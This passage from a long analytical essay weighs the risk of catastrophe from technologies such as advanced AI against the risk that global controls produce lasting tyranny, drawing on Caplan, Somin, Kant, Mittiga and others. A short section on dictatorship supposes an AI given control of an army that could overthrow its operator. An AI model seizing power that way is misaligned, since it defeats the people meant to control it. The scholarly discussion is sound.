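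A researcher for the defence found reports with detailed bomb information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same material as Morland's article. The government dropped the case the next day, and The Progressive published the article in November. The order had blocked the article for more than six months, and the rule is still law.

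No group has built a hydrogen bomb from Morland's article, which suggests that the government overstated the danger. The main reason is probably that a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and the material for an atomic bomb is hard to get. A recipe for a germ that anyone could make at home would be more dangerous, so although the case shows that officials can exaggerate a danger, it doesn't show that they always do.

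### What survived

After more than eighty years of nuclear secrecy, Americans can still vote out the person who controls their nuclear weapons. In 1974, while Congress was considering impeaching him, Richard Nixon told reporters that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead within 25 minutes. His power to kill millions of foreigners did not help him against Congress, the courts and the press, and he resigned that August.

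Protest survived too. In 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated in New York against nuclear weapons. In Britain, women camped for years outside the air base at Greenham Common, where the United States kept nuclear missiles. Britain and France have had nuclear weapons for more than sixty years and regularly change their governments by election.

Scarry's wider claim therefore looks wrong, but the narrower one is largely right. *The arsenal and the ballot box* (2025) takes a similar position and calls nuclear-armed democracies "restricted". Voters have less control over nuclear weapons than over most other policies, but this does not make the rest of their democracy a sham, and some other subjects have similar limits.

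Nuclear weapons may be a misleadingly comforting example, though, because they are nearly useless for governing a country. A president can't use them to win an election or find a dissident, but could use equipment that monitors people's computers to help with both. A secret office that controlled advanced AI would have even more ways to interfere in politics, so its power would be harder to keep separate from the rest of government.

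### Making humanity the thing to protect

Scholars of international relations use the word "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, so that exceptional measures seem justified. This happened with the bomb and, to some extent, with Covid-19. The theory comes from the Copenhagen School, which includes Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan. People can treat drug abuse, for example, as a health problem for doctors and schools, or as an enemy in a "war on drugs" that justifies soldiers and secret surveillance. The theory describes what changes when people accept the second view, regardless of how dangerous drugs really are.

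The threat has usually been to a state. In 2020 the political scientist Nathan Sears proposed "existential security", a policy to protect all of humanity from dangers such as engineered germs and advanced AI. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, respect his work but worry that it could extend the habits of national security to the entire planet.

Hobson and Corry point out that nobody can speak for all of humanity, because people live in unequal countries with different interests. Whoever claims to protect humanity also gets to decide what it needs protection from. Hobson and Corry fear that powerful states could pursue their own interests in humanity's name, through a "global security elite". They note that people have often committed violence in the name of humanity or civilization.

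Their distinction between a threat and a risk is more relevant to whether temporary powers end. A threat is a fairly direct danger that can go away, such as an army on the border. A risk is a condition that makes some future harm possible, and it will always be possible that somebody, somewhere, makes a dangerous discovery. If governments treat this possibility as an emergency, the emergency has no natural end, and they can extend it to almost any kind of research.

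This is a serious warning, but Hobson and Corry do not show that such language has produced global power. It often has little effect. The British House of Commons declared a climate emergency in 2019, but this gave the government no exceptional powers. Many leaders have called AI a danger to humanity, but the United States still has few binding rules for it. A decree requires soldiers, money and a legal basis as well as alarming words. If the danger were real, avoiding alarming words would also be a mistake, because the public could not weigh a threat that had not been described to them.

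### Whether a halt to AI would last too long

According to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called in November 2026 for an indefinite pause on the largest AI training runs. He would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied on the same panel that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

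Edgell and colleagues count emergency measures without a time limit as violations. An indefinite pause sounds like such a measure, but most ordinary laws are indefinite too, and a later Congress could repeal a pause passed as a normal law. If a president imposed the pause by emergency decree, the person whose power it had increased might also decide whether to end it.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a halt to AI would last for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to a man on fire who doesn't want to be put out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people will not forget about it. She finds it strange to assume that people today will make better decisions than people in the future, who could restart AI whenever they thought it wise. She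 also thinks stopping for too long would do far less harm than failing to stop in time.

The blogger wolajacy (2026) takes the opposite view in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that AI progress depends on enormous investment, which depends on momentum. On this view, a pause would frighten investors, and without their money progress would slow to the rate at which chips improve. A permanent ban would be unnecessary because even a short one could ruin the AI business. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

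Some past halts to technology were short and others lasted decades. In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, which the US government relaxed over the next few years. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land because of the noise, and President Trump did not order regulators to lift the ban until 2025.

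AI is probably closer to the biology case. Most people never missed supersonic flights, but more than a billion people already use AI, and many companies and governments would want better versions. Earlier slumps in AI funding, in the 1970s and around 1990, ended within about a decade. Investors might stay away for some years after a pause, as wolajacy expects, but the chips and the published research would still exist, and people would still hope to make a fortune. So Grace is probably right that a halt would end, as long as the people who wanted it to end were free to say so and vote for it.

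The controls might continue after the halt ended. Governments would still want to know who was training powerful systems and whether those systems were safe, and would have good reasons to keep the chip registers, the inspectors and perhaps the interviews with researchers. DNA research resumed within months, but biologists in the United States still work under rules that developed from those agreed in 1975.

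## Whether a worldwide dictatorship could become permanent, and how to weigh that against catastrophe

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant rejected a single world state as a way to end war. He argued that laws lose their force as a government grows larger, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism". He preferred a league of free states, even though its members might still fight one another.

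Kant thought a worldwide despotism would crush whatever was good in people and then collapse into anarchy. In his day a letter from London took around five months to reach Calcutta, and a distant governor could do much as he liked in the meantime. A modern government can watch a street on the other side of the world in real time, so a world state today might not have the weakness that Kant expected to bring one down.

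### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan asked how long such a state could last in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. His starting point, as he summarized it in *What the Future Holds*, was that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. War destroyed Nazi Germany after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began introducing markets.

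Caplan asked whether these regimes were bound to fade or the world had been lucky, and concluded that "succession is the key to longevity". The founders were fanatics, but their successors lost faith when they saw that freer countries were doing better. A regime could keep its future leaders ignorant of the outside world, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so its leaders would see no better alternative and could safely let it stagnate.

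North Korea is an awkward case for this theory. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, even though neighbouring South Korea is more than twenty times as rich per person. Caplan could answer that North Korea has suffered the poverty and backwardness he describes, and that Chinese help and nuclear weapons have kept the regime going. Even so, North Korea shows that a totalitarian regime can last three generations without ruling the world.

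Caplan himself has qualified the argument. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, one of his Econlib posts about George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, he doubts that contact with foreigners would seriously endanger a totalitarian system. He also told a reader on Econlib that Soviet reform "could have taken decades" if Mikhail Gorbachev had never come to power. These remarks fit his theory if comparison with the West mattered mainly through its effect on leaders. But they also suggest that the timing of the Soviet collapse was partly luck, and that a regime that chose its leaders more carefully could last much longer, even with rivals.

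A reader of Econlib (2005) supported Caplan with the example of ancient Egypt, which had few outside influences and lasted for thousands of years. But Egypt had about thirty dynasties and broke apart several times, at least once without a foreign conquest. The pharaohs also could not control what farmers said at home. Peter Turchin, who looks for patterns in historical data, thinks states tend to break down when they have many more ambitious people than top jobs and those people turn on one another. A world government would have the same problem, and it could not unite its elites against a foreign enemy.

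### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and 25 per cent if only one country remains. He also thought a government might use cheap genetic tests for personality to select obedient citizens. With such tests available, he put the risk at 3 per cent if parents remained free to choose and 10 per cent if governments regulated reproduction extensively.

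These figures imply that Caplan thought a single world state was unlikely. If a single state brings a 25 per cent risk and the overall risk is 5 per cent, the chance of getting a single state is at most 20 per cent.

Caplan admitted on Econlib that the 5 per cent involved guesswork, and said that anyone the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously. Nobody has tested forecasts this far ahead. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), a well-known study of political forecasting found that experts became less accurate the further ahead they forecast. The longest questions in that study covered a hundred years, and their answers will not be known until 2097.

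The ranking of the estimates is more credible than the numbers themselves. A lasting world tyranny is surely more likely in a world with one government than in a world with two hundred. But merging all the countries wouldn't necessarily raise the risk by 25 points, because the average for a single state is pushed up by futures in which a dictator conquered everyone else. A federation that democracies joined voluntarily could be much safer.

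The long-run trend is towards fewer states. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) uses an "effective number" of states that gives large states more weight. This number is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each state's share of world area or population. Two equal states count as 2, but a state with 90 per cent of the world and another with 10 per cent count as only about 1.2. The effective number has fallen exponentially for 5,000 years. If the trend continued, it would reach a single state around the year 3700 by area and 5000 by population, both well after Caplan's thousand years. In the short run the ordinary count has risen, with United Nations membership growing from 51 in 1945 to 193.

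A world authority over one technology might not change the number of countries. If nearly two hundred countries kept their own armies, newspapers and laws and shared only an inspectorate, Caplan's 0.1 per cent would be a better guide than his 25 per cent, but only if the inspectorate stayed small and people could compare life in different countries.

### Nowhere to emigrate to

In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the law professor Ilya Somin (2017) sets himself apart from the nationalists who usually oppose world government. He opposes it for the same reason he favours free trade and a strong presumption of open borders, which is that he values the chance to "vote with your feet". A single ballot almost never decides an election, but someone who moves to another country does get a different government, which would be impossible under a world government.

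Emigration has also helped to bring dictatorships down. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. After Hungary opened its border to East Germans in 1989, the East German regime collapsed within months. Leo Szilard left Nazi Germany in 1933, so the Nazis lost one of the people who might have built them an atomic bomb.

In a later version of his essay for the Cato Institute, Somin concedes that a world government might make it easier to move between regions by removing national barriers. But people still couldn't escape its central policies. A strict worldwide control has the same effect on a smaller scale. A scientist who thinks a ban is foolish cannot move to another country to continue the work, because the control is designed to prevent that. This is a loss of freedom even if every government involved is democratic, though a far smaller one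 than being unable to escape a secret police.

Somin also worries that a democratic world government would not stay democratic. As an illustration, he supposes that it has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and says this adds up to 37 per cent over a century. But 37 per cent is the chance that it stays democratic throughout (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The chance of dictatorship is 63 per cent, which makes his argument stronger.

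The length of the dictatorship matters as much as the chance that it starts. Suppose a democratic world has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 2 per cent chance each year of ending and being replaced by democracy. In the long run, the world would spend a third of its time under dictatorship, since 1 / (1 + 2) is a third. If the yearly chance of escape were 0.1 per cent, the share would be 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91 per cent.

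A regime has at least an even chance of lasting a thousand years only if its yearly chance of falling is below 0.07 per cent, or about one in 1,400. Communist rule in Russia lasted 74 years, which suggests a yearly chance nearer one in 74. The regime that Caplan fears would therefore have to be about twenty times as durable as the Soviet one.

### What AI could do for a dictator

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, thinks advanced AI could make a dictatorship permanent. It attributes the fall of past dictatorships to foreign rivals, resistance at home and the problem of succession. A state with much better AI than anyone else might defeat its rivals or simply threaten them, and could then monitor everyone for signs of rebellion. A dictator could also appoint an AI system as successor, with control of the army and instructions to pursue the same goals forever. Digital error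 correction, which repairs data that has changed, could keep those goals from drifting.

AI might also free a dictator from depending on loyal officials. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees for some 16 million people. At the same ratio, a worldwide Stasi would need about 44 million employees, any of whom might leak a secret or refuse an order. In October 1989, security forces in Leipzig did not fire on about 70,000 demonstrators, and East Germany's rulers never regained control. If software did the surveillance and machines carried the weapons, a dictator would no longer be limited by people who might refuse to cooperate.

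MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treat takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from AI escaping human control. They expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade, while people and institutions keep working at roughly their present speed. They calculate that if the last century's events had happened ten times as fast, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. Britain took almost seven years after the Second World War to abolish its wartime identity cards. At the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, about seventy years' worth of new technology would arrive in that time, and the people in power could use it to protect their position.

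MacAskill and Moorhouse also list the lock-in of values separately from the concentration of power. The distinction is useful because a dictator who controls everything may still change their mind, so power can be concentrated without lock-in. Lock-in can also happen without a dictator, for instance if a hundred governments agreed on a set of rules and built machines to enforce them against every later generation, including their own voters.

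These scenarios depend on people being able to control AI very reliably. An AI with slightly wrong goals could overthrow the dictator who gave it control of an army. Nobody knows how to give an AI a fixed set of goals and be sure that it will keep them for centuries. Solving the control problem would remove the danger of AI acting against its operators, but it would also give dictators reliably obedient systems, which they now lack.

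Technology can also help a dictatorship's opponents, for example through encrypted messages. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 per cent. It gives a dictator who has the technology and tries to use it only about a 5 per cent chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. This expectation is reasonable as long as other countries remain outside the dictator's control and have their own weapons.

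### Controlled computing or an open race

The blogger thedavidsj thinks control of computing power would bring control of nearly everything else, and fears that draconian limits on computing could themselves produce a permanent dictatorship, especially while democracies are in decline. On this view, permanently stopping AI would require a permanent totalitarian state. No government could have stopped the printing press worldwide when it was invented, but perhaps one could stop such a technology today. A temporary pause would achieve little, because researchers learn to make AI safe mostly from its failures in use, much as investigators learn from plane crashes, so the remaining option is to keep developing AI and deal with problems as they arise.

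The comparison with aviation works only if people survive the crash, so it is a poor argument against stopping AI that might kill everyone the first time it fails, though a good one against stopping AI whose failures would be small. Enforcing a stop also may not require a totalitarian state, since the chip supply has a chokepoint for now. But the point about timing is strong. A would-be dictator would want a system that could locate and switch off the world's computers, and more governments are moving towards autocracy than away from it.

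Others argue that an AI race with no controls would concentrate power even more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty rests partly on the fear that a handful of people could control the first superintelligence. 80,000 Hours thinks that a country with such a system might become stronger than the rest of the world combined. The winner would not need a treaty, inspectors or anyone's consent to use that power.

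The risk of a permanent dictatorship depends on the kind of control. Under a prohibition, an official who wanted to become a dictator would first have to break the ban in front of inspectors from rival countries, whereas an official in charge of a monopoly would already have the powerful machines. Carlsmith worries most about a coalition that restrains its rivals and approves its own systems, which would have much the same power as the winner of an AI race. A prohibition is therefore the better choice for someone who mainly fears permanent tyranny, provided the inspectors can't use AI that the ban denies to everybody else.

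Measures against the two dangers can also conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, so that no one government can dominate the others. Barnett wants the supply chain to stay concentrated, so that governments can still find the chips. Five democracies with their own chip factories would be harder for a dictator to control than one, but a ban would then need the agreement of all five governments.

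### Thiel's world state

Thiel expects a tyrant to take power through the controls. In lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, he complained that people worry about Armageddon and forget the Antichrist. He named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of the anti-technology leader he had in mind. He also thought the United States was the most likely place for a one-world state to begin and the most likely centre of resistance to it.

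Caplan's theory gives this prediction some support. A country that stops its own science while others continue will soon be weak, so a ruler with rivals can't safely do it, but a world government could because it would have no rivals. Caplan warned in 2008 that overblown fears of doomsday might become "the rationale for world government", and that the result might be worse than the original danger.

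The columnist Ross Douthat challenged Thiel in an interview for The New York Times in June 2025. Thiel has invested heavily in AI, military technology and Palantir's surveillance software, and Douthat suggested that an Antichrist who wanted to impose order on the world might use the tools Thiel was building. Thiel answered that he did not think that was what he was doing. Even if he means no harm, a later government could use the software differently.

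Thiel's portrait also fits history badly. Hitler, Stalin and Mao promised victory, industry and national greatness, not a halt to technology, and they built weapons as fast as they could. Thunberg and Yudkowsky have no army, and most of the people who control armies want more AI.

A promise of safety is also poor evidence of tyranny, because almost every government makes one, for example when it funds fire brigades or vaccination programmes. Thiel is right that fear makes people accept powers they would otherwise refuse, but this applies equally to fear of China, terrorists or immigrants. The danger depends on whether rulers give up those powers when the fear fades, and Thiel's theory offers no way to predict which rulers will.

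### Weighing the two risks

Suppose a control would lower the chance of a catastrophe from C₀ to C₁ and raise the chance of a lasting tyranny from T₀ to T₁. Let k be the badness of the tyranny relative to the catastrophe, so that k = 0.5 means it is half as bad. The expected harm is C₀ + kT₀ without the control and C₁ + kT₁ with it, so the control is worth having if

C₀ − C₁ > k × (T₁ − T₀).

For example, if a control cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 4 per cent, and tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe, the control is worth having as long as it raises the chance of tyranny by less than 12 percentage points. A 5-point rise would be as bad as adding 2.5 points to the chance of catastrophe, which is less than the 6 points gained. A 25-point rise would be as bad as adding 12.5 points, which is more than the gain. The break-even rise would be 6 points if the two outcomes were equally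 bad, and 3 if tyranny were twice as bad.

T₀, the chance of tyranny without a ban, is not zero, because an open race could also end in tyranny. If a race would bring a 10 per cent chance of tyranny and a well-designed ban a 12 per cent chance, the ban adds only 2 percentage points. If tyranny is more likely under a race than under a ban, the ban lowers the risks of both tyranny and catastrophe, and there is no trade-off.

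Estimates of the two risks also have to cover the same period before they can be compared. Caplan's 5 per cent for tyranny covers a thousand years, which comes to about 0.5 per cent a century if spread evenly. *The Time of Perils* (2025) discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about one in six for the risk of existential catastrophe this century, which is roughly thirty times as high. Comparing the original figures without adjusting for the period would wrongly make tyranny look about a third as likely as catastrophe. If Ord's risk continued at the same rate, it would reach 84 per cent over a thousand years.

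Comparing risks over different periods can reverse the answer. Suppose the fall in catastrophe risk from 10 to 4 per cent is for one century, and the control requires a single world state, which raises Caplan's risk from 0.1 to 25 per cent. With k at 0.5, the control seems to do more harm than good, because it lowers catastrophe risk by 6 points but adds about 12 weighted points of dictatorship risk. But if the catastrophe risks stay the same for ten centuries, the control lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 65 to 34 per cent, and this reduction of about 32 points seems to outweigh the added risk of dictatorship.

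Neither calculation deserves much trust, since nobody knows whether these risks will stay constant for even fifty years. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* calls the measurement of such risks speculative. Michael Aird, who collected many of the published estimates in a database, warns that they are probably not independent, because the estimators had often seen one another's figures. He also warns that it is often hard to tell exactly what someone was estimating.

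The formula still helps show where people disagree. Caplan wrote in 2008 that AI and nanotechnology were not clearly a greater threat to his life than air travel. For someone who believes that, C₀ − C₁ is close to zero, and almost no rise in the risk of tyranny is acceptable. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, so for him C₀ − C₁ is very large. The two could agree completely about how bad dictatorship would be and still reach opposite conclusions.

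### Recovery, refusal and revenge

A single value of k does not account for whether people could recover. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that Ord distinguishes a dark age, after which humanity still has all its potential, from a dystopia that destroys nearly all of it. Such a dystopia might be as bad as extinction or worse. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of one that never ends is much lower than 5 per cent, because most long tyrannies would end eventually. Caplan's estimate was for a thousand years, not forever, so the two views differ less than they seem to.

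Suppose that a permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction (k = 1) and that a temporary one is a twentieth as bad (k = 0.05). If a world dictatorship has a 10 per cent chance of being permanent, the average k is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.145. A control that lowers the risk of extinction by 6 points is then worth having if it raises the risk of tyranny by less than about 41 points. If the chance of permanence is 90 per cent, the limit falls to less than 7 points. Making a regime easier to remove can therefore matter as much as making it less likely to arise.

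Most of humanity would survive a disaster at Bostrom's threshold for devastation and could rebuild, so a permanent tyranny might be many times worse. A control that is clearly worth the risk of tyranny to prevent extinction may not be worth it to prevent a disaster of this size.

Some people would not accept even a tiny risk of dictatorship to prevent a catastrophe, like the reader in 2016 who preferred destruction by AI to life under a single agency. They may think that life without freedom is not worth living, or that it is wrong to impose a dictatorship on people even to save them. Taken literally, this position is very hard to hold, because almost every police force slightly increases the risk of tyranny and few people would abolish the police for that reason.

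A more defensible version concerns consent. People accept risks for themselves that nobody else may impose on them, and the formula ignores who makes the decision. A vote in which people knowingly accept a 5-point rise in the risk of tyranny differs from a secret decision by ten officials, even if the numbers are the same. But consent doesn't settle everything, because people who aren't born yet cannot consent to either a lasting tyranny or an extinction that prevents their birth.

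The formula also treats the two dangers as separate. Ćirković, who co-edited the book containing Caplan's chapter, argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that tyranny can cause catastrophe. He points out that Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" of would-be destroyers is not a fixed group, because experience turns people into destroyers. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a young Chinese astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who watches Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. Years later she picks up a message from an alien civilization and, having come to despise humanity, invites the aliens to invade.

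Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the apocalyptic residual. He fears a vicious circle in which surveillance slowly becomes totalitarian and drives more people to want destruction, which creates a need for more surveillance. In the formula, C₁ would rise along with T₁, so a control could increase both risks.

A novel is weak evidence for this, and Ye's main ally in it is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism, not dictatorship. Real cases are mixed. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, was already a militant when Egypt jailed and tortured him in the early 1980s, and many accounts say that prison made him more extreme. But Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to bring on the end of the world, developed in democratic Japan. Tens of millions of people suffered under Stalin and Mao, and very few of them tried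 to destroy humanity.

Even if the effect is real, it might be small. If halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, as Bostrom guessed, doubling it would raise the risk by about as much. A tyranny that multiplied their number by ten would move the world one power of ten along Bostrom's range, which is between a sixth and a third of its length. A good surveillance system could outweigh that increase, unless the people angered by the tyranny included those who ran the system.

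Ćirković accepts that an unlucky world might need something like Bostrom's Panopticon, but he wants governments to try other measures first. He would fund research on how people become destroyers and how to change their minds. He also wants a map of possible technologies that shows where the dangerous ones lie, so that researchers can avoid them. If either measure worked, it would lower the risk of catastrophe without giving anyone new police powers, and governments would then have to justify strict control by the smaller risk that remained. However, the map would itself be dangerous, since a would-be destroyer could use it to find those technologies, and someone would have to decide who could see it.

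## What a benevolent ruler is, and whether benevolence would be enough

The formula for weighing the two risks treats a world dictatorship as a harm. Somebody who trusted the dictator could object that a dictatorship might do hardly any harm if the ruler cared about people and governed them well. The critics' last premise is that good intentions cannot make a dictatorship acceptable, and many critics would say so even if those intentions were real and lasting.

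### Four meanings of "benevolent"

People call a ruler benevolent for at least four reasons:

1. Good aims: the ruler wants what is good for the people under their rule.
2. Good results: those people live better than they otherwise would.
3. A lasting disposition: whatever keeps the ruler from abusing power survives temptation and passes to the next ruler.
4. A kind appearance: the ruler seems to care.

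Joseph II, who ruled the Habsburg lands in the 1780s, had good aims but few of the other qualities a ruler needs. He abolished personal serfdom and let Protestants and Jews worship more freely. He also ordered his subjects to save wood by using reusable coffins, with a trapdoor that dropped the body into the grave. He withdrew that order after an outcry, but other reforms provoked a revolt in what is now Belgium and nearly caused one in Hungary. A few weeks before he died in 1790, he revoked most of his Hungarian reforms.

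A vile government can produce a good result. *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga, 2021) takes an example from the television version of *The Handmaid's Tale*, in which a commander of Gilead, a republic that enslaves women, boasts that it has cut carbon emissions by 78 per cent in three years. A selfish dictator might likewise guard plutonium very well because a stolen bomb could kill him.

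Rome's early dictators were consistently willing to give up power, but they were not especially kind. For about three centuries the Romans gave one man emergency powers for up to six months at a time, and by tradition he handed them back when the job was done. Custom and the fear of disgrace probably explain this better than love of humanity does. One of these dictators, Camillus, captured the city of Veii and sold its people into slavery.

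King Leopold II of Belgium only appeared benevolent. In the 1880s he won international recognition for his private rule over the Congo, partly by promising to fight the slave trade. His agents then forced the Congolese to collect rubber, and took hostages or killed people when they didn't collect enough. Probably millions died from violence, hunger and disease before Belgium took the territory from him in 1908.

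A world authority that is supposed to last for centuries needs a succession of good rulers. Marcus Aurelius was by most accounts a conscientious emperor, but he left Rome to his son Commodus, who was a terrible one. If each new ruler has a 90 per cent chance of being good, the chance that ten in a row will be good is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

### Rule by guardians

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile, Dahl (1985) discussed the old idea that "guardians" should rule, meaning a small elite with the knowledge to see what is good for the public and the virtue to pursue it. He found versions of the idea in Plato, in Confucius and in Lenin's claim that the Communist Party understood the laws of history. He opposed it, but he refused to dismiss it just because brutal and incompetent governments had used it as an excuse. Democratic ideals would also look bad if people judged them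 by everything done in their name.

The argument for guardians has four premises:

1. Some people know much better than others what is good for everyone.
2. Somebody can identify these people, and they will use power well and choose successors who do the same.
3. Everybody else loses little by having no say.
4. Knowing better gives a person the right to rule.

Plato argued in the *Republic* that cities should be ruled by people trained for it. He compared a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate. His guardians would study and serve until the age of fifty before they ruled. They would own almost nothing and hold their children in common, so they would have no family to enrich. Few writers have gone further to protect rulers from temptation, yet Plato expected even this city to decay, because the guardians would eventually make mistakes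 about breeding the next generation and worse people would take over.

The philosopher Hans Jonas came to the subject through ecology. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that technology had become powerful enough to end human life, and that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity. Since forecasts are uncertain, he wanted people to give gloomy ones more weight than hopeful ones. He doubted that rich societies would voluntarily consume less, so he considered a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights". He also considered whether the leaders of such a government would have to deceive people for their own good, as Plato's rulers did with their "noble lie".

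Some critics call Jonas an eco-authoritarian, someone who thinks only an undemocratic government can protect the environment. Dinneen (2014) disagrees in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*. He thinks the passage on tyranny is one of Jonas's gloomy forecasts, written to frighten people into changing while they still had a choice. Jonas's hope that the grim truth might inspire ordinary people without any lies gives this reading some support. But Jonas also wanted restraint "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". He therefore endorsed compulsion as a last resort, but only considered tyranny and mass deception, which he feared people might need.

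Two American writers had already taken similar positions. The economist Robert Heilbroner, in *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), expected population growth, nuclear weapons and environmental limits to overwhelm democracies. He disliked more centralized power but said he was prescribing it as well as predicting it. The political scientist William Ophuls argued in the 1970s that scarcity would force people to choose between ruin and an all-powerful state, and that ecologically competent people would need more say than everyone else. He preferred a milder solution, in which people who learned to restrain themselves could live in small self-governing communities within firm ecological limits.

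Heilbroner was right that population growth was a serious problem, but he overestimated how much force it would take to slow it. The average woman had more than four children when he wrote and has a little over two today. China used brutal coercion, but birth rates also fell steeply in democracies and in many other countries that mostly relied on schools, contraception and rising incomes.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu are closer to Bostrom's concerns. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that it is much easier to harm people than to help them, and that science will let small groups do enormous harm. They also argue that human morality evolved in small communities, so voters care too little about strangers and future generations. They defend more surveillance and deny that people have a moral right to privacy that would rule it out, but they do not call for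 a dictatorship. Their main proposal is research on moral enhancement, making people more altruistic and fair through education and, if scientists can develop them safely, drugs or genetic changes.

Moral enhancement could need a powerful authority too, even though it sounds gentler than policing. Would-be mass murderers are unlikely to volunteer for it, and Bostrom doubted that even halving their number would help much. In a 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu suggested that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory, like fluoride in the water. People who had not yet been morally enhanced themselves would then choose the treatment, and so decide what everybody's conscience should be like.

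### When safety comes first

Mittiga, a political theorist, asks what makes a government legitimate, without claiming that rulers are wise. He distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy. "Foundational legitimacy" means that the government can keep its people safe, now and in the future. "Contingent legitimacy" means that it uses power in ways they can accept. Today this usually requires democracy and individual rights, but in other centuries it required the right religion or ancestry.

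In normal times a government can keep people safe while respecting democratic procedures and rights. In an emergency, those procedures or rights may block the only response that would work. Mittiga thinks safety then comes first, because people have to survive before they can live well. His examples of emergency measures for climate change include restricting meat, censoring climate denial, barring candidates with ties to polluting industries and overturning referendums against carbon taxes. He thinks such measures must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success and go no further than the danger requires. The government must also not be the main source of the danger, as he thinks Chile's was when it sent soldiers against protesters in 2019.

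Mittiga calls his argument a warning, not an endorsement of authoritarianism. But he does hold that safety takes priority, and that authoritarian power would be legitimate if nothing else could prevent a catastrophe. He leaves open whether authoritarian governments are better at dealing with climate change. He denies that climate policy alone could make a regime like China's legitimate today, but thinks this might change if the only alternative were political collapse.

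In *Democracy and Climate Action*, the political scientist Macartan Humphreys found a gap in Mittiga's argument. If a policy can be legitimate only when the country would survive it, and the country would not survive any democratic policy in some crisis, then democratic policies are illegitimate in that crisis. But this doesn't show that authoritarian policies are legitimate. Perhaps no policy would be, for example if the government could stop a plague only by killing everyone in the infected cities. Mittiga also has to assume that some legitimate policy always exists. Humphreys also questions whether survival must always come first, since people sometimes have good reasons to sacrifice themselves.

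Brinkmann's *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe* (2025) reviews the book in which Mittiga developed the argument. Brinkmann accepts that ordinary morality no longer applies if people can survive only by taking what others need to survive. But many dangers are less severe, just as a patient whose doctor predicts a horrible early death should change almost anything, while one who faces a somewhat worse old age might reasonably keep a few bad habits. He also doubts that safety can come before politics, because every society tolerates some crime and some accidents, and how much to tolerate is a political question for its citizens.

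His remaining complaint is that Mittiga's account barely covers international institutions, which is a serious gap when the controls are worldwide. The account seems to make the government of Bangladesh illegitimate for failing to stop a climate disaster that other countries caused. It is also unclear whose safety a world authority must protect when a measure helps humanity as a whole but endangers the people of one country.

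Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, argue that democracies do better than authoritarian regimes on climate. They also deny that climate change is an emergency in the relevant sense, because it is neither sudden nor temporary and legislatures have time to act. Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, responds with the example of an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth late this century unless countries start work now and continue for decades. He thinks this would plainly be an emergency, although it is neither sudden nor temporary. He also replies that hardly any government has done enough on climate and that the evidence favours neither kind of regime.

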